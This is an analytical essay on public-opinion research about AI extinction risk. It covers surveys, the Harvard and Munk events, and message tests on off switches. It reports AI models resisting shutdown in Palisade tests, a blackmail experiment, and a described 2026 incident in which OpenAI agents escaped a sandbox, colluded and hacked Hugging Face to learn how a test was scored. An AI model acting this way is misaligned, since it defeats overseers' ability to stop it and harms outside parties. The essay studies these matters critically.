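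With 500 people spread over eleven texts, about 45 people read each one. If 20% of them go up and 15% go down, that's nine people against seven. In groups this small, chance alone would typically shift the gap between those two shares by about nine percentage points, and the average gap was only five. The exact order of the texts therefore means very little. The broad grouping deserves slightly more trust, because Grace and Young say the arguments they considered worst did roughly worst. But they seem to have noticed the contrast between human processes and new agents only after seeing the results, and with eleven texts it's easy to find some pattern.

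The argument about agents also omits the most important step here, which is why competent systems would seek power. It states that they will "gain the power to achieve their goals", which is roughly the conclusion that Omohundro and Bostrom were trying to explain. None of the ten summaries mentions an off switch. The middling result for agents is therefore little evidence of how persuasive the shutdown argument is, because the survey didn't show that argument to anyone.

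A reader commenting on the post suggested a simpler explanation for the failure of expert opinion. Someone who starts at 11% and learns that experts say 5% or less has a good reason to lower their estimate, so people who did so may have understood the argument. A text about experts with higher estimates might have raised theirs.

Appeals to authority also had limited success in July 2026, when the research firm Engagious played focus groups a message about AI risk that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this appeal was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August the firm replaced the three men's warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, and both groups found catastrophic risks more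 plausible. The story may not explain the change, because the firm also rewrote other parts of the script and didn't randomly assign participants to the two versions. Still, the result fits what Gates's interviewees said about wanting to see examples.

### Objections, sliders and buttons

The first round of the AI Impacts survey had only 40 people. Each argument came with a short list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. A split that uneven would happen by chance perhaps once in eighty tries. Grace and Young removed the objections in later rounds, and estimates went up overall.

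This result may not reflect badly on the arguments or on people, though one reader called it embarrassing for humans. Someone who vaguely assumes that experts have a strong case, then sees four short steps followed by two or three plausible objections, could sensibly conclude that the case is weaker than they thought. The same people often rated the argument as fairly compelling. The reader proposed adding a reply after each objection to test whether people respond to the objection's content or just to whichever side comes last. Nobody seems to have tried this. Grace and Young also compared separate rounds without randomly assigning people to them, so some other difference between the rounds may have contributed to the result.

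The answer format mattered a great deal. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same spot twice. A person who meant to stay at 30% but landed on 33% would count as persuaded.

People changed buttons about as often as they changed typed numbers, which surprised Grace. Buttons should have led to fewer changes, since a small change of mind usually stays within one range. The ranges also make each recorded change large. Grace and Young converted each range to roughly its geometric mean, so 1–5% became about 2% and 5–25% became about 11%. Someone who moved from just under 5% to just over it would add nine percentage points to the total.

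People who saw buttons also gave much lower initial estimates, and a change of 1.3 points is small compared with that difference. Young suggested that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. If he's right, many of these people had no settled probability in mind, and their answers depended partly on the options they were shown.

As expected, the decoy was one of the three texts that raised estimates least, but people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. They may have been agreeing, reasonably, that AI will contribute to music. Every text averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, so the ratings can't be used to distinguish people who thought a claim was true from people who thought it was alarming. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

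Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says she and Young did no careful analysis or error checking. They ran it out of curiosity and published the data for anyone who wants to analyze it more carefully. It is mainly useful as a warning to other researchers, because a survey without a decoy, or with only one kind of answer box, would have given a much tidier result.

### What might make people act

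On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. For the study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), they wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling. On average, a person saw each message about three times. The whole survey produced almost 16,000 of these choices, which is plenty to establish a ranking. Jobs ranked first, children second, weapons third and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18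 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first explanation fits the results badly. The theme of weapons of mass destruction also involves death, yet it did better than inequality. The theme of children did very well even though focus group participants kept bringing up two teenagers who had killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots. The third explanation fits better, since most people have a job or know a child. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms applies to AI.

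Another possible explanation is that many people think extinction from AI is unlikely. The survey can't test this because it included no question about it. It also can't show how many people would act, because every respondent had to pick a best and a worst message each time, even if they would sign every petition or none. The scores only compare the messages with each other, so they would have been the same if all 18 had been twice as moving.

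Even jobs, the winning theme, may not lead to much political action. People in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. One badly received message can also lower a theme's average. Mental health scored low largely because of a single line about an AI therapist, and without that line it scored about zero, the middle of the scale. Since each theme had three messages, extinction might have scored better with three sentences by another writer, though probably not well enough to beat jobs.

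In ordinary polls, too, people who believe AI is a serious threat often don't treat it as a priority. The magazine The Argument (2026) polled 3,008 registered voters around the start of June and found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction named AI, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Expecting extinction seems to have made these voters hardly any more likely to treat AI as a leading political issue. Some of them may have been answering loosely, or may think that politicians can't do anything about it.

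Reading about extinction appears to raise fear of it. Neuroscience News reported that political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, showing some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. The headlines increased fear of such scenarios, but people remained much more worried about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation. This agrees with the message test about what people care about most. It also shows why a low ranking is poor evidence that a message has no effect on belief.

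In the July focus groups, Engagious found that people supported all six policies it proposed whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The firm's summary of its most persuasive message includes a requirement that companies have a "kill switch". A campaign for off switches may therefore not need to persuade anyone that AI systems will resist being shut down.

### What people say when they disagree

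Researchers can let people give their own arguments instead of choosing the arguments for them. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year a survey team showed it to 1,101 Americans, of whom 342 disagreed and briefly explained why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their reasons, and one answer could contain several.

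The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43% versus 28%). Another 23% said that AI wouldn't cause extinction, often without saying why, and 22% said that it wasn't a threat yet. One person remembered writing a paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed.

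Only 8.8% of the objectors said that people would stay in control, and 5% said that AI wasn't capable of causing harm, usually because it lacked intelligence, consciousness or emotions. Two people said that it has no body. If few people gave more than one of these answers, about 14% of the objectors raised AI's ability or motive to escape control.

Some of them raised the exact questions that the shutdown argument is meant to answer. One didn't see why the computer running a dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off". Another thought AI would have no reason to take over because it doesn't experience emotion, which is close to what Zador and LeCun wrote in 2019. Omohundro's argument directly addresses the second person's objection. It is less useful for answering the first, who doubted that the machine could stop anyone from shutting it off, whatever its reasons.

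Taken at face value, these figures suggest that even a perfect explanation of instrumental self-preservation wouldn't change most objectors' minds, because they had other objections. But the statement invited comparisons by naming pandemics and nuclear war, and many people who wrote only that AI won't cause extinction may have assumed that somebody would switch it off. About a third of Field's respondents accepted a similar idea when he put it to them directly. They were a very different group, but far more people normally accept an objection than think of it unprompted.

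Rethink Priorities warns that the reasons people give may be rationalisations, and that someone whose objection disappears may find another. The sample came from an online panel, and the team didn't weight it to match the population. The answers date from 2023, when one respondent cited Siri's dictation errors as a reason not to worry and another said that companies "clearly can control exactly what it does" because chatbots filtered out sexual content. Repeating the question now would cost little and would show whether the control objection has become rarer.

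### Randomised tests that come close

No published experiment appears to have shown lay people a shutdown test or an off-switch example by itself, with a comparison group, and then checked both what they believed and what they understood. Two studies come fairly close.

Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, randomly assigned 100 people, 20 of them his friends and relatives, to one of four short texts. One text explained instrumental goals with the example of an AI that has to design a nuclear power plant. If the AI knew someone would soon turn it off, it would try to stop them so that it could finish the design, "not because it wants to live". This is a good lay statement of the argument, although the text also covered Tetris, King Midas and a chatbot that threatened a philosopher.

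After reading, 79% said that the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. Wilson concludes that public opinion is easy to sway, but he asked people only afterwards whether their concern had changed, and he had no control group that read an unrelated text. In the AI Impacts survey, people gave a number before and after reading, and only 20% gave a higher number the second time. The texts and questions differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but politeness may well have inflated Wilson's.

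The text with the off switch shifted readers least, by an average of 1.24 on Wilson's scoring, compared with 1.88 for a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. With about 25 readers per text, differences of this size could easily be luck. If the result is real, it contrasts with Wilson's experience in conversation, where explaining instrumental goals worked well on friends who said that a machine has no desires. He could choose that explanation to match a friend's doubt, while the survey gave it to readers regardless of their doubts.

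In a larger second study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly examined whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it. They randomly assigned Americans with no computer-science background to different readings and analysed 815 responses. Four groups read neutral articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products, written in more or less human-sounding language. The choice of language made little difference.

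A fifth group of 97 people read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's report on the blackmail experiment. They became clearly more negative about AI's effect on society. They also lost confidence in safety testing, and the data were about 37 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't.

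The survey also included a statement that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Hou and colleagues averaged responses to it and two other statements to measure concern about losing control, and found no clear change in the Doomsday group. This comparison is limited because the statements differed before and after the reading. People first judged claims that were easy to agree with, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards they judged claims that were harder to agree with, including the one about turning AI off, so agreement was bound to drop.

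Comparing the drops avoids this problem, since every group faced the same switch. On the five-point scale, average agreement fell by 0.14 in the Doomsday group, by 0.29 and 0.41 in the two language-model groups, and by 0.75 and 0.69 in the two recommendation groups. After allowing for where each group began, the Doomsday readers therefore ended up nearly 0.6 points more concerned than people who had read about film recommendations. Even if individual changes typically varied by a full point, a gap this large would very rarely arise by chance between groups of this size. The Doomsday readers ended up only about 0.2 points more concerned than the language-model readers, a difference that could be due to chance.

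The language-model readers' packet, though, contained an article on how nobody understands language models, and one of the later statements was that AI may increasingly act in ways nobody understands. This overlap may explain much of why they scored above the recommendation readers. Because the published averages combine three statements, they don't show how people answered the one about turning AI off.

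The results also don't show which of the three Doomsday articles produced the effect. The reading test covered what Claude had threatened to do but not its possible reasons, so a person could pass while believing that Claude was afraid to die. A smaller concern is that the people excluded from the analysis may have differed from those who remained. Hou and colleagues kept 97 of the 100 Doomsday responses but only 162 of 200 in one of the language-model groups, mostly because of the reading test.

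### An experiment on the off switch

A researcher could fix most of these problems by assigning 1,600 people at random to four texts of equal length. The first would explain Omohundro's argument with a new example and describe when the argument fails. The second would describe Palisade's test and how the results depended on the instructions. The third would tell the blackmail story, including that the model had only one alternative. The last would be Grace and Young's decoy about music, since some people change their answers after reading anything.

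With 400 people per text, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.24 points on a five-point scale if answers vary as much as they did in Field's survey. Half the readers of each real text could also see the best objection to it and a reply, which would test the suggestion that followed the AI Impacts survey.

People would type separate probabilities for the existence, prediction and catastrophe claims instead of using sliders, which add noise. Everyone would answer after reading, and half would also answer before. If both halves gave similar final answers, the researcher could be fairly confident that answering the questions beforehand hadn't influenced the later answers.

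Understanding needs problems that none of the texts has already solved. For instance, a system schedules deliveries for a warehouse, and its operator plans to switch it off at noon. The researcher describes three versions of the day and asks in which of them the system has a reason to interfere:

1. Half the deliveries are still waiting, and nothing else can schedule them.
2. Half are still waiting, but an identical system will take over at noon.
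3. The system has finished every delivery, and it will get no more work.

Someone who understands instrumental self-preservation will pick only the first, while someone who thinks the system wants to live will pick all three. The answers would distinguish the two people even if both gave the catastrophe claim a probability of 20%.

The researcher could measure action by letting people donate part of their payment to a campaign for or against off-switch rules. Donating costs them money, unlike saying that a message is compelling. A follow-up a month later could use a different machine.

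None of this would be expensive. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 short responses, and Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for a session that took 38 minutes on average. At those rates, a study of 1,600 people would cost between about $2,500 and $26,400, not counting the follow-up.

If the blackmail readers became the most worried but mostly chose all three versions of the warehouse, the story would be spreading both concern and the wrong explanation. They might then dismiss the danger as soon as someone convinced them that software has no will to live. If the readers of Omohundro's argument solved the problem but gave the catastrophe claim the same probability as the music readers did, their position would be close to Thorstad's, and explaining the argument again would be unlikely to change their minds.

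## Talks, debates and videos tested before and after

In the AI Impacts survey, only a fifth of people raised their estimate of the risk after reading a short argument. A talk or debate lasts about an hour and lets people hear a speaker answer objections, so it might change more minds.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. He made his case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One objection was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience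 then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after the event. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. Audience members chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". They also rated their confidence in that answer and said whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

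About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered before the event and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match both answers for 89 people. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which they report as a rise from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because a median taken from ranges can only stay the same or move by a whole range. The mean, which they calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

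Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Agreement that AI should be a global priority was already at 93% before the talk and rose to 96%, while the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

People who knew less about the subject moved more. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
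|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The result for experts rests on two people. If changes up and down were equally likely, two people would both move down a quarter of the time. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the objections, such as the one about language models, but they call this tentative. The result for newcomers is much stronger. Nine of the fifteen changed their answers, all upwards. By the same assumption, nine changes would all be upwards only once in 512 times.

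The way people were sorted into these groups is a problem, though, because Kestin and Soares asked about earlier exposure only after the event. Someone who had just heard an hour of surprising arguments might well decide they had known only a little before, while someone who had heard nothing surprising might say they had known a great deal. This would produce some of the pattern in the table even if real familiarity made no difference.

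The study also had no comparison group. People often change an answer when they hear the same question twice, but those changes should go in both directions. A split as uneven as 29 to 6 would happen by chance less than once in 8,000 tries, so something about the evening almost certainly pushed answers upwards. It could have been the arguments, an hour of thinking about extinction, or a wish to please a speaker who was still in the room. Kestin and Soares say that anonymity reduces this social pressure but doesn't remove it. A good comparison would have been a similar audience hearing a sceptic, such as LeCun, questioned by an equally tough interviewer. If that audience's estimates had fallen by six points, the main lesson would be that audiences move towards whoever is speaking.

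The loss of respondents is less damaging to the main result. Forty of the people who answered before the event didn't answer afterwards, and they may have been the ones it impressed least. If none of the forty changed their minds, the share who raised their estimate falls from 33% to about 22%. For the upward trend to disappear, though, the number of the forty who lowered their estimates would have to exceed the number who raised them by 23. That is unlikely, since only six of the other 89 lowered theirs. So it is fairly certain that estimates tended to rise among the people who came, but not by how much.

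The audience members weren't typical, since they had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%. AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, but their question didn't assume that companies proceed unimpeded. Because of that assumption, someone at the talk could answer 70% and still expect governments to prevent the disaster. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask whether an AI system would resist being switched off, so we can't tell how much that idea contributed to the rise.

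### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate before an audience in Toronto on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

Griffiths (2023), who moderated the debate, interviewed all four beforehand and asked Bengio why an AI system would want to harm anyone. Bengio gave the instrumental convergence argument. For almost any goal, he said, "a very useful subgoal is self-preservation". To survive, a system might need to control its surroundings, which could mean pleasing people or fooling them. His answer goes very quickly from self-preservation to controlling people, the step that Thorstad disputes.

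Mitchell told Griffiths that current systems have no desires and that people project goals onto machines because the machines can talk. This is a fair warning about chatbots, but Bengio's argument doesn't depend on machines having feelings. LeCun said that people would build machines to be subservient and would test early versions in a closed environment where they could be turned off. He said people wouldn't build such machines if it proved impossible to make them safe.

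The fullest account of the debate is *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, by Karl von Wendt, a writer who openly favoured one side. He reports that LeCun and Mitchell both denied that a superintelligent system would seek power, LeCun because designers would make it docile and Mitchell because it has no will of its own. Von Wendt thought Bengio and Tegmark should have introduced instrumental goals at the start and returned to them each time an opponent said that a machine would have no reason to do harm. If he is right that they didn't build their case around instrumental goals, the vote was hardly a test of the shutdown argument.

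Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. The voting system failed after the debate, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. They first reported 61% to 39%, and later 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the swing as three points and names LeCun and Mitchell as the winners, while the blog Global Nerdy showed a gain of four points. Rounding may explain the difference.

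In a news item a few days later, Munk Debates (2023) wrote that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. This doesn't follow from a 3-point swing, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the same people voted both times, the share who switched could have been anywhere from 3%, all moving against the motion, to 69%, with 36% moving against it and 33% moving in favour.

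It's also possible that nobody switched sides. If half of the people who had opposed the motion answered the email, but only 44% of those who had supported it did, the second vote would come out at 64% to 36% anyway. Von Wendt couldn't find out how many people replied. If 500 did, and they were a random sample of the room, chance alone could easily shift the result by two points and would sometimes shift it by four. He also noticed that a show of hands among the people visible behind the speakers looked almost tied, which might mean that the real swing was larger, though they were a small and arbitrary part of the audience.

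A vote also misses changes of opinion that don't switch a person's side. At Harvard, the share of people who put the risk at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%. A vote with the threshold at 40% would have shown only that eight-point swing, although 39% of the people Kestin and Soares matched had changed their answers. In Toronto, someone whose estimate fell from 95% to 55% may have voted for the motion both times. The motion also specified no deadline or probability, so a person who thought there was a 5% chance of catastrophe could reasonably have voted either way.

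The two evenings suggest that it matters whether the other side gets equal time. One speaker with a polite interviewer clearly moved his audience upwards, while four speakers with equal time produced almost no net change. This is only a guess, because the audiences, dates and questions were so different, but it fits the first round of the AI Impacts survey, where estimates fell when each argument came with objections.

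One commenter under von Wendt's post had agreed with LeCun and Mitchell from the start and thought they had the better arguments, but still moved towards Bengio, mainly because LeCun and Mitchell only made points the commenter already knew. That's a sensible response, since a person's opinion should already reflect the arguments they know, however good, while a decent new argument gives them a reason to change it. This would also explain why newcomers moved most at Harvard.

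In his interview with Griffiths, Bengio said that recent advances had changed his mind about superhuman AI, and he attributed them to more computing power and data rather than to new science. LeCun gave a similar account of Hinton, saying that Hinton had realised a few months earlier that human-level AI might be 20 years away instead of 50 or 100. LeCun's account is weaker evidence than Bengio's because he was describing an opponent's reasons. But Bengio and Hinton were both already alarmed in June 2023, almost two years before Palisade's first shutdown results, so those results can't be what first alarmed them.

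Mitchell claimed that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. The Zurich headline experiments, reported in full in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), found no such effect. The debate audience could not have known this, because the results came out almost two years later.

### News items and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public aware of threats to humanity, tested 14 articles and videos in two rounds.

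The first round, in December 2022, involved 500 American and Dutch people in groups of 50. The material included a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, clips about Stephen Hawking's warnings, and articles from Vox and the Washington Post. The Observatory asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and to estimate the chance that AI would do so. It then showed them one item and asked again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. About 40% of people added AI to their list or moved it higher.

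In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again in groups of 50. This time it also asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10. The published summary omits the first figure for one of the two Time articles.

| Item | Added AI to their list or ranked it higher | Rise in average estimate (points) | Rise in concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI from going rogue | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
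| CNN, with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | – | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article about Hinton | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video about the White House | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

These changes are large compared with the 1.3 points in the AI Impacts survey. This may be partly because a five-minute interview with a professor is more persuasive than a paragraph. But the Observatory had no decoy and no group that watched something unrelated. In the AI Impacts survey, even a text about AI and music led some people to raise their estimates.

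The question about three events is also a strange measure after a video about AI wiping out humanity, because attentive viewers have just heard one possible answer. Adding AI to the list may only show that they remember what they watched. It's more surprising that about half of the viewers of even the most effective items did not add AI or move it up. The measure is also one-sided, because the Observatory counted anyone who moved AI down the list as showing no effect. If AI Impacts had counted this way, it would have reported that its arguments worked on 20% of people and omitted the 15% who moved in the opposite direction.

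The Observatory suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust. More than 80% of those who saw the items from The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time had some trust in the outlet, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items. However, trust can't explain why one Time article raised estimates by 11 points and the other by 4. With 50 people per item, some of the gap may be chance. The content probably matters too. Yudkowsky's article called for shutting down AI development altogether, while the Fox News video covered the White House's response to people's concerns and may not have given viewers much of an argument.

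None of these measures shows whether people learned why a machine might resist being switched off. The CNN item featuring Russell was among the most effective, but the Observatory didn't test whether viewers could repeat his reasoning. A viewer could have learned only that a distinguished professor was worried.

The Observatory's most useful finding may be that more people came to name AI as a likely cause of extinction without being shown any videos. In December 2022, about 7% of people mentioned AI when they first listed the three most likely causes. By April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, about 12% did. (The Observatory calls this growth of 178 percent, but it is 78 percent.) In a later round with 300 participants, the Observatory put the figure for the American public at 24%. News and everyday experience of AI have evidently led many people to see it as a possible cause of extinction.

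### Reported and measured change

The most impressive result in this area comes from the study with the weakest design. After spending an average of three minutes reading one of the texts from Wilson, 79% of people said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% who were "much more concerned", and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. At Harvard, only 33% gave a higher estimate after an hour.

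The difference is mostly in the question. Kestin and Soares asked for an estimate twice, while Wilson asked only afterwards how the text had affected people's concern. To answer Wilson's question accurately, people have to remember how concerned they were three minutes ago, compare that with how they feel now, and say so if nothing has changed. Saying "no change" can also feel rude, particularly to a friend or relative.

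Wilson's question does have the advantage of picking up changes too small for the Harvard ranges. Someone at Harvard who went from 42% to 58% would have given the same answer twice. People can also become more concerned about a danger without thinking it more likely, simply because they are now thinking about it. So some of the 79% may have been reporting a real change that a probability estimate would have missed. Wilson could have checked this by asking half of his participants for a rating before and after reading, and comparing their ratings with the other half's reports.

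He also misread one of his statistics, taking a "medium" effect size for concern as confirmation that the texts moved people. The statistic, Cohen's *f*, measures how much the results for the four texts differ from one another. It would be zero if all four had raised concern equally, whether by a lot or not at all. With 25 people per text, chance alone would typically produce a value of about 0.18. Wilson's values were 0.228 for concern and 0.176 for regulation. He may be right that people are easy to persuade, but these numbers aren't evidence either way.

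### Whether the change lasts

None of these projects surveyed the same people again weeks later. The Observatory acknowledges that it measured only short-term effects and calls for longer studies. The Munk Debates audience did vote after going home, but only because the voting system had broken.

The Harvard results are weak evidence that such changes may fade. Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about the subject gave estimates similar to those of people who had heard only a little. After it, the people who had heard only a little gave higher estimates than the others. If each talk or article permanently raised a person's estimate, the people who had heard a great deal should have started higher, since they had presumably encountered several already.

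Alternatively, newcomers at an event with such a title may already be unusually worried, or well-informed people may have heard good counterarguments as well as alarming arguments. Kestin could distinguish these possibilities by sending the same questions to a future audience a month after the event. He would also need to question people who had signed up but been turned away at random, because a dramatic news story during that month could raise everyone's estimate. The Observatory's figures show how much public opinion can change among people who haven't attended an event.

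Gates's interviews are the best evidence so far that some effects last. About half of the AI researchers who replied five to six months later said their beliefs were still different. But Gates asked them the same kind of question that Wilson asked. Each researcher had also spent most of an hour in a private conversation, so it would be unwise to expect the same effect from a five-minute clip.

In talks, debates and videos, somebody else tells the audience what machines will do. Someone who pressed an off button and watched the machine keep working might remember that longer than being told about it, but they might also think it was a trick or conclude that the machine was afraid to die.

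Palisade's robot dog would be well suited to testing whether seeing an AI resist shutdown makes people more worried, because the model prevented its shutdown in 52 of 100 simulated trials. If a museum let each visitor press the shutdown button once, about half would see the robot stop and half would see it keep going, at random. The museum could ask all visitors the same questions as they left and again a month later. If both groups became equally worried, the worry would have come from the exhibit's subject rather than the robot's behavior.

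## The AI agent incidents of summer 2026 and the polls that followed

Experimenters set up the situations in which models blackmailed an engineer or kept a robot dog running. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents attacked a company that was not part of any experiment. This gave sceptics a real event to respond to, and over the next three months several pollsters asked Americans how worried they were about AI.

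### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that neither company knew at first what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

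METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

The figure of 700 out of 1,200, or 58%, is not a misbehaviour rate comparable to Palisade's percentages. Palisade ran each trial separately, whereas these agents were in contact, so one agent's idea could spread to hundreds of others, which makes the attack statistically closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

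At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. One of the models was Mythos 5, which had wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.

These cases are strong evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of their agents, but only indirect evidence about self-preservation. An agent that breaks into a company to learn how a test is scored may not care what happens to it after the test. METR's finding does fit the broader idea of instrumental convergence, because the agents apparently broke rules to get information that would help them do well. But a system that pursues one means to its goal won't necessarily pursue another, as o3's contrasting results on shutdown and blackmail suggest.

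Investigators could look for better evidence of self-preservation in the agents' records. They could check whether the agents hid more carefully when they expected someone to stop them, and whether they kept going after learning how the scoring worked. An agent that stopped at that point would have been treating its own operation as a means to an end, if it had considered its operation at all.

The incident also shows how an off switch can fail even when the system doesn't resist. Someone has to know that a system needs stopping, and which one. For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI had not identified its own agents as the attackers. This supports the sceptical forecasters of 2023, who cared more about ability than motive.

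### An incident and a test as evidence

Thorstad's best objection to Palisade's test, that nobody could be harmed in it, is much weaker here because Hugging Face was a real victim. Critics also can't say that the researchers searched through hundreds of prompts to find one that would produce an attack on an outside company, since nobody wanted that result. But OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something, so the attack was far less surprising than a similar one by agents booking flights would have been.

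An advantage of tests is that researchers can repeat them with changes. Rajamanoharan and Nanda rebuilt Palisade's experiment, changed the instructions and saw the resistance disappear. Nobody can responsibly rerun an attack on a real company to find out whether a clearer instruction would have prevented it, and outsiders depend on the developer's records. An incident also doesn't show how common the behavior is without a count of similar agents in use. The 700 attackers would be 0.07% of the total if developers ran a million such agents that summer, but 35% if they ran two thousand.

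Tests are better than incidents for finding out why a model does something, but incidents provide better evidence of whether the people in charge would notice and stop it. Most sceptics have based their confidence on people doing so, which is very hard to study in a laboratory because the experimenters are already watching.

### An off switch that almost everybody wants

A month before the attack, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that 86% of likely voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, while 6% disagreed. The institute, which researches and polls on advanced AI, ran the survey itself on 10 and 11 June, with 1,007 people from online panels. Agreement was 88% among Democrats, 83% among Republicans and 74% among voters under 35.

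As with lawmakers, support for an off switch doesn't show that voters expect AI systems to resist being shut down. The statement mentioned no cost or mechanism, and it used the word "guaranteed" even though researchers have not solved the shutdown problem.

The format probably raised the figure as well, because some people agree with almost any statement that sounds reasonable. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they agreed, disagreed or weren't sure about three statements on keeping control of AI, and between 82% and 86% agreed with each. Support ranged from 59% to 78% on its eight questions about federal oversight, which took other forms. The subjects differed too, so format can't explain the whole gap. One of the three statements also said both that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should ensure somebody deals with it, so a voter who accepted only the first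 claim had no good way to answer.

In the same survey, 57% preferred to ban data centres when the alternative was a local data centre with no AI rules, but support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative came with rules. Support for an off-switch might well fall below 86%, similarly, if the question included a realistic drawback such as a slower or less reliable service.

### The September polls

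Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) gives the total as 63% and reports little difference between the parties. In The Blaze's breakdown, however, 72% of people on the left chose one of those three answers, compared with 61% on the right.

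CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. According to *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people misusing them. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

On 30 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults produced with the university's schools of computing and business. In it, 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

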